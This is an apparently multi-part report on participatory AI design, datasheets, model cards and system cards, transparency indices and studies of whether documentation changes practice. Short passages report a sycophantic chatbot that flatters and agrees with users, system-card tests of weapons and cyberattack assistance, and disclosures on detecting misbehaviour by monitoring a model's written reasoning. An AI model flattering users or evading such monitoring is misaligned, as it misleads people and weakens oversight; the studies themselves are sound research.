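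If the four had put the far pantry first and the middling one second, the near pantry would have won with 12 points to 10 and 8. The Borda rule therefore helps a minority willing to compromise more than it helps one with unusual priorities. Since the same personal rules determine the votes on every donation, someone with unusual priorities could lose again and again. One volunteer found that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. She still thought the algorithm was fair, but she trusted the charity less.

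Huang and colleagues tried to protect minorities with a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups by how they voted, and in this case it produced two, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, its score would be 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, and it would be left out even though about three-quarters of all participants supported it.

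*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. That is too harsh with respect to the smaller group, which can block a statement that most people like, but it fits minorities who don't vote as a bloc. If 90% of each group supports a rule about disability, the score is 0.81 and the rule passes, even if the objectors are the disabled participants. The method also removes whatever the two groups disagree about, so the constitution gives the least guidance on the most divisive questions. Where its principles conflicted, Huang and colleagues left the trade-off to the model.

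Averaging can produce a result that neither side wants. Some participants in Pittsburgh favoured large organisations and others favoured small ones. If the charity averaged the views of two equally strong camps, an organisation's size would have no effect. The algorithm combined rankings instead, and used averages only to show participants how the groups differed. An average can also hide who disagrees. OpenAI's figure of 80% could mean that everyone agreed with the ranking model four times out of five, or that four-fifths of participants always agreed and the rest never did. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research.

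Deliberation, in which people discuss a question before deciding it, gives a minority a chance to change other people's minds, which no formula can do. But confident speakers can dominate a discussion, and if it ends without agreement, people still have to vote or someone has to decide. The three projects used little deliberation. Five people in Pittsburgh attended a one-hour workshop on how much each group's vote should count. Participants on Polis voted on one another's statements without discussing them, and Huang and colleagues think discussion might have led to more considered views.

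People may also express different preferences depending on how they are asked. One of the charity's employees favoured poor areas when she wrote a scoring rule by hand, but gave more weight to travel time when she chose between pairs of recipients, which reminded her of her daily work. She decided that the second rule was more realistic, and it was used to cast her vote. If the researchers had offered only the first method, her vote would have supported different pantries.

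### Can participation be more than a show?

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses participation to make an unequal arrangement look fair. They point out that machine learning already relies on a huge amount of participation. Workers label images, web users sort photos to prove they are human, and drivers' phones supply data for traffic predictions. Much of this happens without consent or pay. Experts may also consult people and ignore what they say, as can happen when a city requires a workshop before approving a building project. Sloane and colleagues would prefer long-term partnerships that benefit both sides, but doubt that a company selling machine-learning products can offer them.

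Participation doesn't have to serve the company. *Power to the People* (2022) gives the example of Turkopticon, a tool that lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, support each other and assess the people who hire them. But when a company or its researchers run a project, they decide whom to invite.

Lee and colleagues did not invite the people in Pittsburgh who eat the food, explaining that the charity had no contact details for them and that these people didn't know how the deliveries worked. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The lack of contact details is a real obstacle, but the second reason is weaker, because none of the participants had a background in programming either, and the researchers taught them how an algorithm ranks things. All but one of the participants were white, and volunteers needed a car and free time.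 Lee and colleagues planned to include the pantries' clients in a later version.

The larger samples had gaps too. Huang and colleagues couldn't balance theirs by race, because the survey company didn't track it, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. OpenAI's participants had to read English. Even in a perfect sample, the members wouldn't have permission to speak for anyone else, and Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their constitution expresses the will of the American public.

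A reasonable reply to Sloane and colleagues is that organisations can pay participants, publish what they did with the advice, and give participants authority over a system's goals. Pay is the easiest of these, and Sloane and colleagues recommend it. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, so someone who attended all four main sessions earned a little over $40. Even this modest payment addresses the complaint about unpaid work, but it doesn't prevent consultation for show, since a company can pay people and still ignore them.

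Publishing a response to stakeholders' advice makes it harder for a developer to ignore that advice quietly. OpenAI reported which kinds of proposal it adopted and which it didn't, and released its survey data. Huang and colleagues released the participants' statements and votes, along with examples of statements that didn't qualify. Outsiders can use this material to challenge the developers' choices, which they can't do with Microsoft's account of its clinicians. Publishing a response may also help keep people involved. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation with no tangible result can wear participants out. But a company can still publish a bad reason for rejecting advice and face no consequences.

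Giving stakeholders authority over goals answers more of the objection, but it is the authority organisations are least willing to give up. OpenAI made all the decisions itself. Huang and colleagues let the public write principles, but chose the cut-off and the final wording. Participants had the most power in Pittsburgh, where their rankings determined the algorithm's output. Even there, the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm, the researchers had picked the factors after earlier interviews, and the staff ended up with nearly half the votes.

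Eight of the Pittsburgh participants came to see the charity more favourably, some because they had learned how hard its decisions were. Lee and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it probably is. But better opinions of the organiser are poor evidence that participation was genuine, because an organisation that wanted people's approval without giving them any power would be just as pleased with that result.

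None of these projects gave participants the right to reject the system altogether. Residents of Boston did stop a system, but by protesting against a finished design rather than through consultation. Lee and colleagues recount that the city had an algorithm for scheduling school start times, which its developers had designed to reduce racial disparities. The developers had overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected, who objected, and the city never adopted it. If the developers had consulted residents earlier and been willing to drop the project, they might have saved themselves the work or produced a schedule that people could accept.

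## What do datasheets, model cards and system cards disclose?

Most people affected by a system never take part in a consultation. To learn about it, they rely on what its developers document and publish, usually in datasheets, model cards and system cards.

### What each document asks for

Electronic components come with a datasheet listing their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed the same for data. Their questions for dataset creators follow the life of a dataset: why the team is creating it, what it contains, how the team collected, cleaned and labelled it, what uses it suits, and who will distribute and maintain it. For example, a team has to explain who paid for the data, what is missing and why, and whether the people in the dataset consented and can withdraw that consent.

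Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They want the team to read all the questions before collecting any data, while it can still change its plans, and then answer each group at the matching stage. One question asks whether the data are a representative sample of some larger set. The hiring company would have to say that its records cover only the people it hired, a limit that later users of the data need to know about.

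Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019. Their template covers the model's intended and unsuitable uses, its training and test data, its cut-off scores, and its results for separate groups and for combinations of groups, such as older women. It ends with ethical considerations and caveats.

Companies rarely release a model without adding filters, instructions and limits on access. System cards describe the model together with these additions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, a difference that a document about the model alone would leave out.

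| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | When in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The people who create the dataset | Developers deciding whether to use the data | While gathering data, with updates for new versions |
| Model card | The model's developers | Developers and buyers deciding whether to use the model | After testing, before release |
| System card | The laboratory that releases the product | Researchers, policymakers, business customers | At release, sometimes with later corrections |

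### A model card for the screening model

Here is an invented card for the hiring company's model, using the test results from the earlier example of a quality gate.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 4, by the recruitment data team. Replaces version 3. |
| Intended use | Ranking applications for sales jobs, for a recruiter to read. |
| Unsuitable uses | Rejecting anyone automatically. Filling warehouse or office jobs. |
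| Training data | 1,900 sales staff hired since 2019. The model predicts first-year sales. We have no results for people we turned away. |
| Cut-off | 60 out of 100, which 27% of test applicants reached. |
| Results | Shortlisted 60 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women. Ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.11. We have not compared age groups. |
| Ethical considerations | Managers assign sales territories, so sales figures may partly reflect whom they favoured. |

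The card still needs an entry on limitations. The company could write:

"The model may reflect biases in its training data. Users should exercise appropriate judgement."

That is true of practically every model, so it gives a recruiter no reason to do anything differently. A useful entry would be more like this:

"We scored the old applications of 340 sales staff who later met their targets, none of them in the training data. The model would have rejected 22 of the 40 who had taken a career break of over a year (55%), and 90 of the other 300 (30%). Recruiters should read applications with long career breaks without looking at the score."

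The second entry specifies the affected group, the size of the problem and how the recruiter should respond. It also took much more work, because somebody had to suspect a problem with career breaks and test for it, whereas a company can write the vague entry without testing anything.

### Internal records, public documents and explanations

The hiring company could keep this card to itself. Internal records can contain details that a company wouldn't publish, such as which managers gave women unusually low ratings, and the people writing them may be more candid because outsiders won't read them. The impact assessments and consultation logs described earlier are mostly internal. Publishing a document lets applicants, journalists and researchers challenge it, but also gives the company a reason to leave things out. If the company publishes a shortened version, readers generally can't tell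 what it removed.

Neither version explains an individual decision. Suppose an applicant with a two-year career break scores 52 and misses the shortlist. She could learn from the card that the model often rejects good applicants with career breaks, but not whether her own break made the difference. To find out, the company could score her application again with the break removed. If the score rose to 63, she would have her explanation, but the test wouldn't show how the model treats everyone else.

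### How much of the form developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of what model cards contain, uses October 2022 data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fewer than half of the site's 74,970 models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to search the 32,111 cards for keywords to identify their sections.

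| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers of popular models did better, but even among these, most cards had no section on limitations.

A card can include a section that nobody thought about. About 85% of the environmental impact sections matched the template text of two automatic model-building tools. Only 30% of the limitations sections discussed limitations of the data, and 27% discussed those of the model. Since 17.4% of cards had a limitations section, about 5% of all cards discussed each kind of limitation. In the top 100, 89% of the limitations sections included disclaimers that protect the developer more than they inform the user, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production".

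Newer counts don't show whether cards have improved, because each measures something different. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation measures in over 90%, compared with 15.4% in Liang and colleagues' study. Different samples and definitions could explain much of that gap. About 60% of the 100 cards covered bias and fairness, but often superficially.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, using a tool that turns a model's documentation into a standard, machine-readable inventory. On average, the tool filled only 19.5% of the inventory's model-card portion. It found a licence for 73% of the models and a named dataset for 39%. These figures probably understate what developers wrote, because the tool may miss information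 that a person would find in a card's text. They better indicate what a company could check automatically across hundreds of models.

Even long model cards can omit important information. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) selected 48 cards of at least 1,000 words from the thousand most popular models. They found that 45 gave no cut-off scores, 44 gave no results for combinations of groups, and 13 did not include ethical considerations. Some of the missing cut-off scores are reasonable, because many of these models generate text or images and have no cut-off to report. The lack of results for combinations of groups is harder to justify in models that many different people will use.

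A card can also fill every section of its template and still omit information that ethics guidelines require. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) derived 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation formats, three studies of model cards and ten actual cards, then checked which sources covered each requirement. All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results, but developers tended to neglect explainability, fairness and user autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions about a system. Ten cards are too few to support precise percentages, but earlier studies had praised five of them, so a random sample would probably have looked worse.

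Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that the original template may be part of the problem, because it puts "ethical considerations" at the end as a vague category. A developer may not know what to write under that heading, whereas a question such as "Can a person appeal against the model's decision?" requires a specific answer.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses companies instead of individual cards. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on which other products are built. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and at other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

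*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the Index, scored 13 companies. IBM received 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 40.69, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Most published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well without being good at the task.

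The fall from 58 to 40 reflects several changes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that this edition was the first to change the indicators. The researchers added new topics and raised the standard for several old ones, so a company could publish the same information in both years and lose points.

The set of companies changed too. DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney were all new, and all scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, roughly halving the fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. For companies that didn't submit one, the researchers gathered the information themselves and may have missed things that an employee would have known to include.

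Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, which a change of indicators cannot explain. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025, including Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while IBM and Writer scored higher. Scoring the same documents against both years' indicators would make it much easier to tell how much of the drop came from withdrawn information and how much from stricter marking.

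The Index also measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company can earn a point for revealing how it pays the people who produce its training data even if it pays them badly. Low scores also need careful interpretation. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores companies on how they disclose changes to models after release, warns that a low score shows a lack of public evidence and doesn't imply misconduct.

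The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study from October, still used 24 of its indicators to examine what developers disclose about a model's initial training. A separate assessment of models for use in the German public sector, *MÖVE* (2026), scored 39 of them on 21 questions based on the documentation criteria in the European Union's AI Act. The average was 64%. Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed to comply with the Act, scored highest, with 38 out of 42. Both the questions and the models were different, so the higher average isn't evidence of a recovery since 2025. But IBM and Swiss AI show that a developer can disclose far more than most do.

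### System cards at the leading laboratories

System cards have grown much longer. Workroom Productions (2026) counted six pages of assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards from several laboratories. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which would take an ordinary reader over two hours to read. Campsie and colleagues found the cards so hard to compare that they condensed them into trading cards.

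Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports tests of whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems or speed up AI research. It also covers bias, child safety, mental health and the model's behaviour as an agent.

The card includes unflattering results that pure advertising would have omitted. In tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations, it did worse than its predecessor on surveillance and influence operations. An employer who wanted to screen applicants with Opus 5.5 would still have to test it for that purpose, since general tests of bias can't show how it would rank a particular company's applicants.

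Some laboratories have published cards less reliably. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, too late to be of much use to customers who had already started using the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. According to Campsie and colleagues, xAI published no extensive card for any Grok model until Grok 4.6, which Free Systems' *Model Cards* dates to August 2026.

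System cards published on time can still contain errors. The day after Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of findings by an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected figures labelled with the wrong model's name. Such mistakes are hardly surprising in documents this long, and Anthropic listed the corrections at the front. If a company corrects a card without saying so, people who relied on the earlier version may never find out.

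Laboratories that report on the same subject may not produce comparable results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about how well developers can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. All three now publish test results, and OpenAI reported a notable decline for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic defines and measures the main concepts differently, so readers can't directly compare the results to see whose model is easiest to monitor. The paper's own scores are somewhat subjective, because two of its authors assigned them on a five-point scale that defined only the top and bottom.

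Outsiders often can't repeat the tests either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal testing methods, large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public can't use. It adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with others and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. The card also includes independent tests by a British government institute. These deserve more weight than the company's own tests, although Anthropic wrote the card that reports them.

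The newsletter article *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that a system card can reveal the basis for releasing a product without proving the decision right. Gebru and colleagues likewise did not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains.

### Cards written by AI

Writing documentation is tedious, and AI can now do much of it. Toma and colleagues built one system that rearranges existing cards to fit a standard template and another that writes new cards from a model's files and research papers. They tested both on the 48 long cards described above.

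Rearranging was fairly safe, but people still had to correct invented or misinterpreted material in about 10% of the sections. The AI often guessed the intended users when the original card hadn't specified any. This is a problem because the developer has to decide the intended use. If an AI infers that the hiring company's model is "for HR professionals", the card will look complete even though nobody has decided whether recruiters may use it to reject applicants automatically.

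Toma and colleagues had a jury of other AI models check the newly written cards, and it judged 26 of the 48 (54%) entirely correct. Most of the others had an error in just one section. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were claims that the source didn't support. Sometimes the sources conflicted. For one speech-recognition model, the AI repeated a technical setting from the research paper, but the model's configuration file gave a different number.

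The 54% figure warrants some caution because Toma and colleagues did not check the jury's verdicts by hand. The jurors also saw only the files that each card cited, so they could catch a misquoted number but not a serious limitation that the card left out.

Toma and colleagues also counted the empty sections. The AI filled in some that the human authors had left blank, reducing the number of cards without cut-off scores from 45 to 33. But it left out caveats and recommendations, probably the parts a user needs most, more often than the human authors did. The number of cards without caveats rose from 3 to 12, and the number without recommendations rose from 3 to 11. The AI also depended heavily on research papers, which many models don't have, and it can't report problems that nobody wrote down, such as managers underrating women.

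Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets for a different reason. They wanted the questions to make people reconsider their choices while they could still change them. A team that generates its datasheet after collecting the data loses that chance, even if the datasheet is accurate. A sensible compromise might be to let AI fill in facts such as file sizes and training settings, and require a named person to write the intended uses and limitations.

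## Does documentation change what engineers and users do?

The hiring company can write in its model card that recruiters should ignore the score for applicants with long career breaks, but this helps those applicants only if recruiters follow that advice. A few researchers have studied what people do after writing or reading these documents, but most of their experiments are small.

### How documentation is meant to help

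Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies. They identified four ways in which documentation could improve how organisations manage AI:

- It could inform later users, who might decide against a dataset or model that doesn't suit their purpose.
- It could help teams communicate, for example by giving a lawyer and an engineer the same page to discuss.
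- It could prompt ethical thought, either in the people who answer the questions or in those who read the answers.
- It could improve practice generally. People who have to justify a choice in writing may choose more carefully, and auditors can check the record later.

Winecoff and Bogen found limited direct evidence that documentation leads to better governance. For 26 of the 37 formats, they list only a feasibility analysis, in which somebody fills in the form for an example system. This shows that people can complete the form, but not that completing it is worth the effort. The original proposals for datasheets and model cards are both among these 26. For another four formats, Winecoff and Bogen list no evaluation.

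The reviewed studies also suggest why documentation may not help much. Employers seldom reward it, and the people who write it often don't benefit from it, so they rush it or copy text from documents about other systems. Many formats don't fit the tools that developers already use. Readers may not understand a document, and they can't easily ask its author if the author works for another company, as when an employer buys a screening model instead of building its own.

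Even people who recognise an ethical problem may lack the power to fix it. Winecoff and Bogen describe a company where the staff who labelled data knew that identity is complicated. The company still sorted people into mutually exclusive races because business demands largely determined how it documented race.

Winecoff and Bogen describe a more encouraging result from research by Shen and colleagues with Wikipedia communities, in which people documented a system by discussing its trade-offs together. This led to better-informed decisions about design and deployment, though the discussion may have helped more than the document.

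### An experiment with a flawed face dataset

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet makes engineers notice ethical problems. She recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, and gave them a task from a fictional jewellery chain. The chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot "suspicious behaviour". Participants had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use a sample of 171 photographs for the task. Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to also receive a datasheet.

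Boyd had planted several problems. About 71% of the photographs appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people, so a model trained on them might work badly for everyone else. The people in the photographs might not have agreed to this use. Shoppers would lose some privacy, and the shops might treat people as criminals before they had done anything. In the datasheet, Boyd acknowledged the lack of diversity under ethical considerations and mentioned that the people pictured might not have consented, but she left out the problems with the shops' plans.

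Boyd used the think-aloud method, recording engineers' voices and screens as they worked and said what they were thinking. This let her see whether they raised an ethical issue before anyone mentioned ethics. She then interviewed them, starting with their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
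|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Chance could easily explain the difference between the engineers with a datasheet, seven of 11 of whom (64%) raised an issue unprompted, and those without one, of whom four of 12 (33%) did. If the datasheet made no difference, the same eleven engineers would have spoken up whichever group they were in, and random assignment would put at least seven of them in the datasheet group 15% of the time. Fisher's exact test also counts results at least as unlikely in the other direction, which add another 7% and bring the p-value to about 0.22, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

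The study was too small to detect even a fairly large effect, so its result doesn't mean that datasheets have no effect. If a datasheet raises the share of engineers who speak up from a third to nearly two-thirds, an experiment would need 40 to 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The recordings are better evidence than the totals. Four of the seven engineers raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, so it probably prompted them. One engineer joked through much of the document and dismissed sections as irrelevant to the task. But after reading that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it, the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Technical passages could also prompt ethical concerns. Another engineer began to worry about "racist machine learning" after reading that the photographs were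 a random sample.

By the end of the interview, though, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had raised an ethical issue. They evidently knew about such problems but hadn't mentioned them, and Boyd suggests that some may not have thought ethics was relevant to the task. If so, a manager could get much of the datasheet's benefit by asking engineers about ethical issues. Boyd recommends asking only from time to time, because engineers who are asked at every meeting could eventually start answering "no" automatically.

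Winecoff and Bogen interpret the study as showing that engineers in both groups struggled to make concrete plans for fixing the problems they noticed. Many wanted a better mix of people in the photographs, but they disagreed about whether it should match the shops' customers, match the American population or include equal numbers from each demographic group. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, and one of them then realised that facial features also differ. Many engineers worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything about it.

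The clearest difference between the groups' plans was that four engineers with a datasheet considered replacing the dataset, and none without one did. Taken alone, this result has a p-value of about 0.04. But the engineers suggested so many things that at least one comparison was likely to look significant by chance. At least one of the four also had a technical reason for considering a replacement, since the photographs didn't look much like security footage. Another experiment could test this difference properly by naming it in advance as the main outcome.

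The setting may have made the datasheet look less useful than it is. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias in policing was constantly in the news. Engineers would probably need more help to notice a less familiar problem, such as how a hiring model treats career breaks. But Boyd's datasheet was also unusually frank. Real documents often leave out limitations, and a vague one would give engineers less to notice.

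### Prompting people as they write

Boyd's engineers read someone else's document, whereas Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, studied the people who write model cards. Although Hugging Face labels each model's description "Model Card" and offers training in how to write one, they found that these descriptions covered about as much as those on the code-sharing site GitHub that never mentioned model cards. They concluded that encouragement has to come while people are developing the model.

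DocML is an add-on for a program in which data scientists write code and notes side by side. It displays the sections of a model card next to the code, with a short explanation of each section and links to good examples. If someone tries to export a card with empty sections, a message suggests filling them in. DocML also links parts of the card to the code they describe, which makes it easier to check the card against the code.

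Bhat and colleagues tested DocML with 16 people who had shared a model before, and randomly assigned half of them to use DocML. Everyone received code and a poor model card that contradicted the code in three places. They spent about 20 minutes choosing a model and completing its card, then another 20 building a new model and updating the documentation.

Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, for example noting that the model used race and ethnicity, while none of the eight without it did. This difference could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.20). Because of a technical fault, one of the three could use DocML only at the end of the second task. Excluding that person, the result is two out of seven against none out of eight.

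DocML did not help people correct the card. Its users fixed 9 of the 24 planted errors (three per person), while the group without the tool fixed 10. The recordings suggest that the prompts mainly changed what people paid attention to. Most DocML users read the explanations of sections such as fairness, while the other group concentrated on the model's performance and spent a lot of time looking for the relevant code.

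The experiment compared what people wrote, so it doesn't show whether anyone who noted the use of race considered removing it from the model. Bhat and colleagues say the effect of the prompts is hard to measure because everyone had just heard about model cards. In ordinary work, people may forget what a card should contain, so the prompts could help more, but people could also start dismissing them.

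### When employees fill in the form

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) gives some reason to expect people to rush through such forms. In the summer of 2020, the researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, twice each. Between the interviews, they asked participants to answer all 51 datasheet questions about a dataset from their own recent work. The researchers wanted to learn what people need from documentation, not to test datasheets. Participants received the questions as a 15-page form, without the usual advice on when to answer each one.

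Most participants thought documentation was useful, and some said the questions had made them think. But they generally didn't connect the questions with responsible AI until an interviewer prompted them, sometimes more than once. When the form asked whether there were any tasks the dataset should not be used for, five people answered with some version of "no", and others mentioned only legal or policy restrictions. Participants were used to checking whether they had permission to use data, which is different from considering whether they should use it.

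In Boyd's interviews, by contrast, almost everyone could name an ethical issue when asked. The risks may have been easier to see there because her engineers were looking at a plan for identifying thieves, while the people in this study were describing data they used every day. A long form is also easier to ignore than a person waiting for an answer, which is a reason for the hiring company to have a colleague ask the questions aloud, at least for the sections on intended uses and limitations.

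The interviews also show that the company did little to encourage this work. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant told Heger and colleagues. The same person complained that colleagues glance at the team's notes and then arrange a meeting to ask about them. The notes may still lead to better questions, but someone who expects nobody to read a document has little reason to write it carefully. Winecoff and Bogen warn that busy staff may automate documentation without oversight.

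One team started keeping its own short datasheets after developing a model with data whose origin nobody had recorded. A team member described the data as very useful in itself but useless without documentation. Missing documentation can therefore affect whether a team uses a dataset, although this team was mainly worried about where the data came from.

Heger and colleagues asked their 14 participants to choose fixed datasets, the kind datasheets were designed for, but ten chose datasets that kept growing. Several weren't sure what counted as a dataset or which point in time to describe. The hiring company would face the same difficulty if it added new recruits to its training data every month, because a datasheet written in January would no longer match the data used in June.

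### Better cards for 42 models

A larger intervention tested whether better model cards affect which models people download. Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. In November 2022, a researcher on the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model, taking about 40 minutes per card on average. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change. Subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first removes the effect of anything that influenced all the models equally, such as a quiet week.

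They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.01. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by only 2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%), compared with 2.4% for the comparison models, so the new cards seem to have had no effect in that batch.

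Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't convincing, because Thanksgiving was on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches, and should have affected the comparison models too. It is at least as likely that a few models in the small second batch happened to become popular.

Liang and colleagues did not publish a combined estimate. A simple average over all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%. Weighting each batch by the precision of its estimate gives only about 3%, barely more than the rise among the first batch's comparison models, which did not get new cards. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that better cards increase downloads, and Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomised studies. These might now have to compare good cards with poor ones, since Toma and colleagues found that 993 of the thousand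 most popular models already had a card.

Even a clear increase in downloads would not show that the cards had done any ethical good, because a download count doesn't measure who took the model or what they did with it. If the hiring company shared its screening model with an honest card, some employers ought to read about the career breaks and choose something else, so a card that prevented harm could reduce downloads. Downloads could also rise because a card made a biased model easier to install.

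More recent research suggests that ease of use matters a lot to downloaders. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, linked popularity to features that included longer cards, sample code, and links to source code and research papers. The 31 features it measured did not include sections on limitations or misuse. The researchers also read 18 popular cards and found material on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. These findings don't show that cards make models popular, since the developers of a popular model also have more reason to write a good card.

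### Whether readers choose differently

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined 500 models and found only a weak positive correlation between how complete a model's card was and how well the model performed. A thorough card is therefore weak evidence of a good model, so a buyer would have to read what the card contains, and not everyone can understand it. Winecoff and Bogen cite a study in which people without technical training used documentation to assess a model's risks, and many of them could not correctly identify what the model was for.

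Short labels that summarise a model's properties are one response to this problem. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), participants in a user study thought such labels would help people make decisions and help experts communicate with non-experts. The researchers suggest that labels could nudge people towards better choices. But this evidence covers only what people think of labels, and they might choose the same model with or without one.

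*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, which tested whether a warning changes how much a chatbot influences people. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Participants saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

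The notice that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. Both warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot. The largest effect was a fall of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust, so about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the typical person who saw the warning did (50% would mean no effect). People who saw the warnings still felt just as understood and cared for, and the warnings had limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed them.

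This test favored disclosure in some ways, because the warning was short, appeared when people needed it, and described the exact flaw in the system they were using. Readers of a model card have to find the relevant limitation first, and most of the people a model affects never see its card. A recruiter who has read that a score is unreliable for applicants with career breaks might still be swayed by a low one. Hiding the score for those applicants would be safer than relying on the warning.

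An employer choosing a screening model has more time to compare products than someone in the middle of a personal conversation, and may have an expert to help. It might well reject the hiring company's model after reading the figures on career breaks. Researchers could test this by offering employers the same two models and including those figures in only half of the cards.

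## Do internal reviews change or stop projects?

Developers can't ignore reviewers who control their budget or release date as easily as readers can ignore a model card. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether reviewers use that power. Microsoft, for example, carried out nearly 3,000 reviews in a year but didn't report how many led to a change or a refusal. A Stanford research fund, a machine-learning conference, OpenAI and the police supplier Axon are more informative examples because in each case somebody recorded what happened after reviewers objected.

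### Holding back grant money

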